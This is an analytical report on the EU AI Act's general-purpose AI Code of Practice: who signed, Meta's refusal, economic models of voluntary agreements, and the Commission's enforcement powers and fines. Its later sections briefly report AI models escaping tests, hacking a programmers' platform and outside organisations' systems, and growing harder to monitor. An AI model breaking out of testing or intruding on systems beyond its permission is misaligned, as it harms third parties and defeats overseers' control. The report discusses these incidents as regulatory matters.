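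A signatory can break the Code without breaking the Act, as the deadlines for reporting incidents show. Under the Code, a signatory has ten days to report that its model was involved in a death. Article 55 of the Act requires only that it report "without undue delay". A signatory that reports on the twelfth day has broken the Code, but it has broken the Act only if the delay was "undue". It might not be if the company spent the two extra days confirming that its model was involved. If the company had no good reason for the delay, the Commission could point out that the company itself had accepted ten days as reasonable.

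A signatory that breaks the Code therefore faces indirect consequences. It can no longer rely on the Code for the duty concerned and must show in another way that it complied. It also weakens its claim to a lower fine and gives the AI Office a specific place to start an investigation.

### Is the Code voluntary only in name?

Firms that do not sign the Code can expect more questions, a suggestion that they compare their own measures with it, and no credit for commitments if the Commission fines them. Signing may therefore be less voluntary than it appears. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's briefing, says the Code has moved from a voluntary framework to "something far closer to a baseline for proving compliance". It adds that the good-faith treatment of signatories could create a two-tier system.

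The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations". On this view, the burdens all come from the Act, which requires every provider to assess systemic risk and be able to show that it did. The Code is one way of doing so. The extra requests to non-signatories also need not be punishment, because the AI Office has to ask them for information that signatories already send in a detailed report before each release. That explanation is believable if the requests decrease once a non-signatory has explained itself well. If a non-signatory with paperwork as good as a signatory's still gets more requests, they start to look like a penalty for refusing to sign.

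The Commission is right that a provider can refuse to sign the Code without breaking any rule. The Act requires the Commission to assess whatever the provider offers instead.

The objection has more force against the gap analysis. Article 41 shows how EU legislators write a rule when they want firms to match a text or do just as well. A provider that departs from common specifications must justify that its solutions meet its duties "to a level at least equivalent thereto". Article 53(4) requires only "adequate" means from a provider that refuses a code, and those means could be adequate while demanding less than the Code does. A line-by-line comparison can obscure this because it presents every difference as a gap. If the AI Office required non-signatories to match the Code on each line, it would be applying the stricter test from Article 41, which the legislators left out of Article 53.

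## Why did most developers sign and some refuse?

Most of the leading American and European developers signed. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other fourteen are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer was on the list.

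Most of these companies took on little by signing, because few of them train models large enough to fall under the safety and security chapter. A firm such as Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, commits to a documentation form and a copyright policy, and the Act requires documentation and a copyright policy anyway. Signing was a substantial commitment for perhaps eight Western companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI), and of those only Meta refused outright.

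The list has shrunk since August 2025, when Euronews counted 26 initial signatories. The Commission gives no reason on its page. The big companies that Euronews named at the time, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were all still on the list. Meta still had not signed almost fourteen months after refusing.

The absence of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers is harder to interpret, because the list of signatories does not show whether a company considered the Code and rejected it or never answered the invitation.

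### What the companies said

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that Meta would not sign it. He posted the announcement on LinkedIn, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Euronews quoted him as saying that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", though he did not say which ones. A Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* adds that Meta shared other businesses' concerns about "over-reach".

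xAI was a little more specific. When it signed the safety chapter at the end of July 2025, it said on X that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

Google signed the whole Code but also criticized it. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. He worried about departures from existing EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. His view is close to Kaplan's, so disliking the Code cannot by itself explain why Meta did not sign.

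Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, hinted at what signatories wanted in return when he told Reuters that the company welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry". He said Microsoft would probably sign, though it had not yet read the documents. The European Commission also offered signatories "streamlined compliance".

### Does the Code go "far beyond" the Act?

Kaplan named no measures, so the fairest test is to compare several measures from the Code with the article each is supposed to implement.

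| Measure in the Code | Nearest duty in the Act | Does the Code go further? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55) | No, it adds detail |
| Report a death within ten days | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55) | It puts a number on the duty |
| Keep crawlers away from known piracy sites | A policy to comply with EU copyright law, in particular with owners' opt-outs (Article 53) | Arguably |
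| Send the AI Office a Model Report by release day | Keep technical documentation and hand it over on request (Article 53) | Yes, on timing |
| Divide responsibility for systemic risk inside the company | None on internal organisation | Yes |

Kaplan has a point about the last two rows. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risk but lets it decide who does the work. The Code also covers board committees and executives' job descriptions. A company could do excellent safety work under a different structure without breaking the Act.

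The early report is a weaker example than it seems, at least for a company deciding whether to refuse. Meta avoids the Code's format and deadline by not signing, but it still has to show the AI Office what it did instead.

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining only if they have lawful access to them, and the Code's ban on getting around paywalls follows fairly directly from that. The rule on piracy sites goes further, because it requires companies to exclude whole websites. Still, it would be odd to say this goes "far" beyond a duty to have a policy for complying with copyright law.

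The Code contains measures that the Act's text does not, but Kaplan exaggerates how far they go. Breaking one of them is also not in itself a breach of the Act, which somewhat weakens the complaint.

His other reason was legal uncertainty, but refusing to sign creates even more of it than signing does, because a non-signatory has no agreed list of measures to point to. Only signatories, however, face uncertainty about how heavily the Commission will count a broken promise against them.

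Meta could have signed some chapters and not others, as xAI did when it signed only the safety chapter. An objection to the copyright chapter or the safety chapter alone therefore doesn't explain why Meta signed none. Either it objected to all three chapters or it saw some advantage in not signing anything.

### When a voluntary agreement is worth accepting

Economists have modeled this kind of choice for pollution control. In the standard model, from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), a regulator offers a polluting firm an agreement, and the firm knows that if it refuses, the legislature may pass a law.

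SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides that follows Charles Kolstad's textbook on environmental economics, lays out a simple version in three steps. First the regulator proposes an amount of pollution to cut. Then the firm accepts or rejects. If it rejects, the legislature imposes its own target with probability *p* and does nothing otherwise. The firm accepts if

cost of the agreement ≤ *p* × cost of the law.

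Cutting a unit of pollution costs less under the agreement because the firm can choose its own method.

In an example with invented numbers, removing a unit of pollution costs a firm €2 million under the law and €1 million under the agreement. The benefit to society of removing another unit starts at €10 million and falls by €1 million with each unit removed. A sensible legislature requires removal until the benefit of another unit equals its €2 million cost, which happens at 8 units. The law would therefore cost the firm €16 million.

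If the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, rejecting the agreement has an expected cost of €8 million. The firm will therefore accept any agreement that costs it up to €8 million, which corresponds to 8 units. If the chance is 25 percent, it will accept at most 4 units.

The law would bring a net benefit of €32 million, so at even odds, waiting for the legislature is worth €16 million to the regulator. An agreement to remove 2 units is worth the same (€18 million of benefits less €2 million of costs), so that is the least the regulator will accept. Both sides therefore prefer any deal between 2 and 8 units to no deal, and the outcome depends on who bargains better. At a cost of €1 million per unit, the ideal amount would be 9 units, but the firm will agree to that only if the chance of a law is at least 56 percent.

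This matches the general results in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection* (1997), an earlier working paper. With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and it is generally stricter when a law is more likely. If the threat of a law is strong enough, the agreement can reach the ideal level, but it may not.

Glachant (2004) is more pessimistic. In its model, the polluter can lobby the legislature, and the agreement is not legally binding, so the polluter may not keep it. Under those assumptions, a voluntary agreement never reaches the ideal level, although it is sometimes better than the law that a lobbied legislature would pass.

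#### Why one firm can stay out while others join

When several firms are involved, each has a new temptation to leave the work to the others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical factories that each emit 10 units. The regulator wants to cut total emissions to 16 units and will tax both factories at $4 per unit if they miss the target.

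If both factories join, each cuts to 8 units and earns $96. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other doesn't cut and earns $100. If neither joins, both pay the tax and earn $64. So a factory does best by staying out when the other joins and by joining when the other stays out, which means that one joins and the other free-rides.

The target is still met, but wastefully, because one factory makes all the cuts, including the expensive ones. Combined profits before tax are $184, compared with $192 if the regulator had imposed the tax. Dawson and Segerson show that the pattern holds in a larger industry, where a group of firms joins and the rest benefit without joining.

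The AI Act applies to Meta whatever the other companies do, so Meta cannot free-ride in quite this way. But it does benefit from their signatures without having promised anything. The Commission may adopt detailed, binding common rules if a code is missing or inadequate, and that is less likely as long as other companies keep the Code going.

### What changes when the law already exists

In the pollution model, accepting the agreement prevents legislation. In the EU, the law already exists and still applies to firms that sign, so what matters is the chance that the Commission will notice and punish a poor effort, rather than the chance of legislation.

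Two American programmes that Innes and Sam (2008) describe are closer to the EU's situation because they ran alongside existing environmental law. In the older one, the US Environmental Protection Agency promised that companies would face "no special scrutiny" if they stayed out and get no relief if they joined. A later programme, Performance Track, rewarded participants with less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. The EU's offer looks more like Performance Track, except that companies outside the Code can also expect more questions.

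A company deciding whether to sign the EU Code has to compare two totals:

- **If it signs:** the cost of the Code's measures, plus the expected fine for falling short of the Act anyway.
- **If it refuses:** the cost of its own measures, plus the cost of proving that they are adequate, plus the cost of extra scrutiny, plus the expected fine.

Refusing to sign pays when a developer saves more on measures than it spends on all the additional costs of being outside the code. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works, and they assume a fine of €100 million. With an active regulator, the yearly chance of that fine is 2 percent for a signatory and 12 percent for a non-signatory. With a weak regulator, both chances are a fifth as high, and the regulator accepts a short letter as proof.

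| Illustrative yearly cost, € million | Sign, active regulator | Refuse, active regulator | Sign, weak regulator | Refuse, weak regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance measures | 30 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| Proof that own measures are adequate | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Extra scrutiny | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected fine | 2 | 12 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| **Total** | **32** | **39** | **30.4** | **23.4** |

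Refusing saves this company €12 million on measures. It adds €19 million in other costs under the active regulator, so the company signs, but only €5 million under the weak regulator, so the company refuses. Any company that would save between €5 million and €19 million would make the same choices, so weak enforcement makes refusal profitable for more companies.

A company that would spend €28 million on safety even without the Code saves only €2 million by refusing. The proof and the extra questions would cost it €3 million even under the weak regulator, so it signs in both cases. SRCC's slides describe this as a general drawback of voluntary programmes, in which the best performers are the most likely to join and the worst stay out. A list of signatories may therefore reflect how companies behaved before the Code more than what the Code changed.

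The table probably makes weak enforcement look better than it is, because it assumes that signatories spend the full €30 million even if nobody checks. Without checks, a company can sign, skip the expensive parts and still get the good publicity. This is Glachant's problem of the agreement that does not bind, and a weak regulator could end up with many signatories but not much safety.

#### How strong is enforcement in practice?

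*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began in August 2026. That is a small team to check the work of companies that each employ thousands, although the unit does not need to examine every model equally closely.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent to EU leaders in November. The nonprofits pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify information such as computing power and test results. If they are right, the chance of getting caught is low for everyone, and the real situation is closer to the right-hand side of the table.

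The same newsletter reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents, which suggests that signing does not spare a company from scrutiny. The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. Because these questions followed specific incidents, we can infer little from them about how the AI Office treats a signatory and a non-signatory with equally clean records. That comparison matters because extra scrutiny is supposed to be one of the main consequences of refusing to sign.

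### What Meta does without the Code

Meta publishes much of what the Code would have asked for. On 8 April 2026, it announced a new version of its safety framework and a risk report on its latest model, Muse Spark, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. It described the new framework as significantly more rigorous than the old one.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The Code requires every signatory to assess these risks as well as those from harmful manipulation and from radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta says it works on other risks outside the framework, and the Act lets companies comply by means other than the Code, but the AI Office has an obvious reason to ask what Meta did instead about the risks its framework omits.

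Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* follows a familiar procedure. It presents the test results and the evidence behind the launch decision, and concludes that using the model in the Meta AI assistant leaves an acceptable level of risk. Three months later, the next version came closer to the limits. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, says the model reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta added several layers of protection, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model.

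A signatory would go through much the same steps as Meta, but the AI Office could rely on them. Meta wrote the framework, its preparedness and security teams wrote the July report, and it can rewrite the framework whenever it likes without breaking a promise to the AI Office. A signatory also sets its own limits, but it has promised the Office a framework with certain contents and a report by a certain date.

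Refusing has not kept Meta from releasing models or selling in Europe. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 7 December, Meta announced its personal AI agent for EU users (Meta, 2026, *Meet Muse*). Kaplan's side had warned that over-reach would hold back AI in Europe. One product launch does not refute that, since Meta might have launched sooner or offered more under lighter rules. But the company evidently still considers the European market worth serving under the current rules.

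By 2026, Meta's practice of publishing model weights had become a less convincing explanation for its refusal to sign. Weights are the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers, and a company cannot monitor how people use a copy they have downloaded, so some of the Code's measures are awkward for open models. But Meta released the first Muse Spark without its weights. In October, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the company was opening a model for programming and agents while keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself. Refusing the Code also does not help with open models, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin notes. Mistral also publishes weights, and it signed the Code.

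This makes Meta's refusal harder to explain by cost. A company that already runs the tests and writes the reports should not save much by staying out. Perhaps the copyright measures or outside testing would cost Meta more than its competitors. It may also expect few questions and small fines, or place a high value on being able to change its own rules. Meta's public statements do not show which of these explains its refusal.

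Independent comparisons do not clearly separate signatories from the rest either. The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on safety in July 2025, just before they had to decide whether to sign. The three with the highest grades, Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C−), all signed, as the model predicts. Meta and xAI both got a D, but xAI signed the safety chapter and Meta did not. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, failed. Because the grades predate the signatures, they cannot show whether signing improved any company's conduct.

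To find that out, someone would have to compare what Meta tells the AI Office with what a signatory tells it about a similar model. Outsiders cannot currently do this, because signatories send their full Model Reports to the AI Office and are required to publish only summaries.

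## What can the EU do to a provider that did not sign?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, test its model, require changes, take the model off the EU market and fine the firm. These powers, in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act, apply whether or not the provider signed the code. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot act themselves, because Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

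Firm B, the non-signatory in the earlier example, used only its own staff to test a model with strong hacking abilities. Suppose it has released the model, and the AI Office has read the firm's report and has doubts.

| Step | When the Commission can take it | If the firm does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Fine |
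| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information was insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Fine for refusing access |
| Order to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Fine |
| Order to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern | Fine |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Fine |
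| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The firm offers them in a structured dialogue | The Commission can reopen the case |
| Interim measures (Implementing Regulation) | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a breach at first sight | No separate ground for a fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | The Commission has five years to collect |

### The letter

The AI Office will probably begin by talking to Firm B. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, "technical compliance dialogues" are the Office's first tool of choice, and the formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough. The Act also lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" before it sends a request, seeks access to a model or requires a measure. This dialogue is optional, so Firm B cannot delay the case by insisting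 on one.

Outsiders can also prompt a case. A company that builds products on Firm B's model has a right to complain about it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a channel for such complaints and a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers. The Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

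Under Article 91, the Commission can then ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. In Firm B's case, it might ask for the complete test logs, the hours staff spent on each test and the firm's reasons for not bringing in outsiders. If the firm has already filed a gap analysis, the Commission will probably base its first questions on that.

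The Commission can now fine Firm B if it intentionally or negligently ignores the request or gives an incomplete or incorrect answer, even if the Commission never shows that the cyber testing was inadequate.

### Testing the model

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even when the firm's paperwork is in order.

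The Commission requests access in a formal decision that specifies the technical means, the components and the deadline. Access can extend to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and testers may inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Testers can have all the access that the firm's employees have, and the Commission worded the rule to allow even more. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a dispute about a copyright policy would hardly justify a demand for the weights.

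This kind of access matters for a model like Firm B's because ordinary customers reach the model through filters that block requests to write attack code. Testers who have the weights can study the model without those filters and find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The decision can also set minimum speeds, so the firm cannot provide access that is too slow for the tests.

The Commission may require Firm B to switch off logging of the testers' activity as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. Otherwise Firm B could read the AI Office's questions, train the model or its filters on them, and present a better result a month later without making the model safer in general.

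The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can pick members of the Scientific Panel directly or choose from a standing list, after checking each expert's ties to AI companies, including any contracts with the firm or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Firm B can object to an expert it thinks lacks independence, and the Commission may end the appointment if the firm proves this beyond doubt.

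An evaluation could give the Commission evidence that Firm B's staff missed something in their own testing. For example, experts might take two days to make the model break into a test network that Firm B had reported as safe. That would not prove negligence, because good testers miss things too, but it would be far better evidence than a comparison with the Code.

### Orders, promises and withdrawal

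The next step under Article 93 is a "request" for measures, though the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

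The Commission's power to order compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. Firm B's problem falls under Article 55, so the Commission cannot order the firm to hire outside testers until it has evaluated the model and found a serious concern. It can, however, fine the firm for breaching Article 55 without taking those steps.

The only condition for withdrawal is that it be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission would need less evidence to withdraw Firm B's model from the market than to order a better filter. A court would be unlikely to accept that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission would therefore be wise to evaluate the model before taking either step. Firm B also has a right to be heard beforehand. Article 94 applies the EU's general law on product checks, which gives a company at least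 ten working days to respond unless the matter is urgent.

At this point Firm B can still settle if its model carries systemic risk. If it offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, Firm B might offer to let two outside teams test every new model for three years.

Under such a settlement, a formal decision would bind a firm that refused the Code to the commitments it had negotiated with the AI Office, whereas a signatory can leave the Code whenever it likes. If the firm broke its commitments, the Commission could reopen the case. In return, Article 101 would require the Commission to take these commitments into account when setting a fine, as it does for commitments made in a code.

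### When the Commission cannot wait

Because evaluations and hearings take time, the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

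Interim measures are better suited to a provider that never assessed a risk than to one that assessed it inadequately. Suppose criminals are using Firm B's model to shut down hospitals. If the firm never assessed the risk of cyberattacks, the Commission could block the model within days and resolve the details later. If a decent internal team did assess the risk, a breach would be much harder to find at first sight.

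Firm B's lawyers could also argue that the regulation goes beyond what the Act authorised. The Act let the Commission lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Those words do not obviously cover a power to keep a product off the market before proceedings have begun, and none of the regulation's six recitals (the paragraphs that explain its purpose) discusses such a power. The Commission can answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the new rule only governs how quickly it can do so. The Court of Justice would have to decide.

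### From preliminary findings to a fine

The Commission may investigate Firm B for months before it formally opens proceedings. Once it has opened proceedings and decided it has a case, it sends the firm its preliminary findings. The firm gets at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The reply can be up to 50 pages, excluding evidence in annexes, and the Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives late.

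Three weeks is short for a reply that might have to explain hundreds of tests, particularly as Firm B cannot see the Commission's file until the findings arrive. It then receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the firm has named in advance may see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not tell the firm's staff what they read. The Commission can withhold its internal papers and, in exceptional cases, other documents whose disclosure would do too much harm.

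These rules could matter a good deal in a dispute about the state of the art. To show that serious developers use outside testers, the Commission might cite reports that competitors sent to the AI Office. Firm B's own engineers would be best able to explain why its model was different, but they would see only the redacted versions. Its outside experts could read the originals but would have to build the defence without passing them on. A competitor that sent its documents voluntarily is taken to have agreed to this access.

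If the firm's reply is convincing, the Commission closes the case. It can reopen the case if the firm's information proves incomplete or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

Otherwise the Commission adopts a decision and sets a fine, taking into account how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Firm B can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 provides for fines only. The Implementing Regulation mentions "periodic penalty payments" (charges that grow until a firm complies) in its rules on time limits, but an implementing regulation cannot create a penalty that is not in the Act.

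#### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if it continues, from the day it stops. The five years restart whenever the Commission requests information or access to the model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

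Suppose Firm B's breach ends on 1 March 2028. If the Commission did nothing, the five-year limitation period would end on 1 March 2033. If the Commission sent a letter in January 2033, the period would run until January 2038. Another letter in 2037 would restart the five years, but the ten-year cap would end the period on 1 March 2038. Firm B therefore gains little by answering slowly in the hope that time runs out. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine.

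### How large the fine can be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Article 101 uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the maximum for a fine imposed on Meta in 2026 would depend on its 2025 revenue, which it reported as $200.97 billion. The small developer below is hypothetical, and the conversion uses the average 2025 exchange rate of about $1.13 to the euro.

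| | Meta | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | $200.97 billion (about €178 billion) | €20 million |
| 3 percent of turnover | $6.03 billion (about €5.3 billion) | €0.6 million |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| **Maximum fine** | **About €5.3 billion** | **€15 million** |
| Maximum as a share of turnover | 3 percent | 75 percent |

The fixed amount sets the limit for any firm with a turnover below €500 million. The maximum could bankrupt a small developer. Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, protects small firms by applying the lower of its two amounts, but Article 101 uses the higher one for everyone. Small developers have to rely on the requirement that a fine be proportionate.

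Meta would be very unlikely to pay anything close to €5.3 billion. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms that allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. That was a little over 1 percent of the maximum. The same share of the AI Act's maximum would be roughly €70 million, less than the €100 million assumed in the earlier comparison of the costs of signing and refusing. A company of Meta's size could easily pay that, and losing the EU market for even a few months would probably hurt it more.

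### "Simple request for information"

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, gives the date and the letters' title, "Simple request for information". Mätzler's firm acts as the EU representative of several providers, so he had seen the AI Office's approach directly.

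More than 30 companies received requests. They are in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission did not name any of them (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Virkkunen told Euractiv only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. She also said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in very close contact with some. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had heard from the Commission, and none replied immediately (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

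It is therefore not publicly known whether Meta got a letter, but some non-signatories almost certainly did. The Commission's September list of signatories had 22 names, including xAI, which signed only one chapter. If more than 30 companies received requests, at least nine were not on that list.

#### What the letters asked

One set of questions required developers of advanced models to explain how they protect a model from theft by people or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A second set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these included firms that had not published the required summary of their training data and firms that had ignored earlier informal questions.

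Mätzler concludes from the letters that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the AI Office does expect this, it is asking for more than the Act does, because a non-signatory has to meet the Act's duties, not follow the Code's chapters. But the wording is Mätzler's, and he may have used the three chapters as shorthand for the duties they cover.

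The AI Office asked about outside evaluators, although Article 55 does not mention them. A non-signatory can answer truthfully that it uses none and explain what it does instead. The AI Office will also learn from the answers how common outside testing has become among developers, which it would need to know before arguing that the practice is part of the state of the art.

#### Does a firm have to answer?

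Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer what is called a "simple request" for information, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. To compel a reply, the Commission adopts a formal decision. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, works in a similar way. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) describes an initial request about the AI features of the Bing search engine, sent on 14 March 2024, and a legally binding request in May that gave Microsoft ten days to reply.

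The AI Act provides for only one kind of request. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider does not. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Virkkunen had also told a member of the European Parliament that answering would become mandatory in August 2026.

The Commission can therefore fine a firm for ignoring a request for information, even one titled "simple". In practice, the firm will probably get a second chance. Euractiv reports that the Commission can respond to silence with a new request, after which the firm risks a fine. That would be sensible, because a firm fined after the first request could argue that the word "simple" had misled it.

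### What has followed

The next known requests went to two signatories. In July, OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic reported that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to an October Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

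Under the Act, a request for information comes before any formal proceedings, so this is an earlier stage than the investigation of the two companies described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine under Article 101.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel could alert the AI Office to a particular model, and that alert would be enough to start an evaluation even if the developer had answered every question.

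The Commission has let at least one apparent breach pass without a public penalty. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The article also cites Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, who thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing and resources to use them quickly.

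All these incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, considers the question open because the Act regulates products and depends on when a product reaches the market.

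The Commission's reading makes better sense of Article 55, since a firm can do little about a model's dangers if it starts assessing them only on release day. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the plain words of the exemption. The exception for real-world testing gives it only limited support, because a model that escapes a closed test reaches the real world by accident, not as part of a planned test there.

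Uncertainty about whether the Act covers testing matters more for a firm outside the Code. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their promises under the Code, which include reassessing risk after a serious incident. The AI Office can raise those promises with the two companies even while lawyers argue about Article 2. It cannot do so with Meta, which did not sign the Code and which Borak also lists among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. If Meta disputed that the Act covers testing, the AI Office would have to settle that question first.

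Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that how the Commission handles the first cases will influence whether developers take the Code seriously or see it as a gesture. So far, the Commission has not publicly gone beyond the first letter with any non-signatory.

### The assistant as well as the model

The AI Office can also act against Meta through its products. The Act distinguishes a model, such as Muse Spark, from an AI system, which is what people use, such as the Meta AI assistant. National authorities enforce the rules for most systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI gave the AI Office separate powers over some of them, in Articles 75 to 75d.

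According to the European Commission, these powers cover a system in two cases. Either the same firm provides both the system and the model underneath it, or the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (one with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU), regardless of who made the model.

Meta meets both tests. It develops Muse Spark, the model behind its assistant, and it offers the assistant inside Facebook and Instagram, which the Commission designated as very large platforms in 2023. If Meta replaced Muse Spark with another company's model, the AI Office would still supervise the assistant on those two platforms. The AI Office also supervises the personal agent that Meta announced for EU users in December, as long as the agent runs on one of Meta's own models.

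The Act has separate rules for AI systems. A chatbot has to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Images, video and audio that a system generates need a machine-readable mark, although systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add it. The Act also bans some uses, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and since 2 December it has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The heavier rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027.

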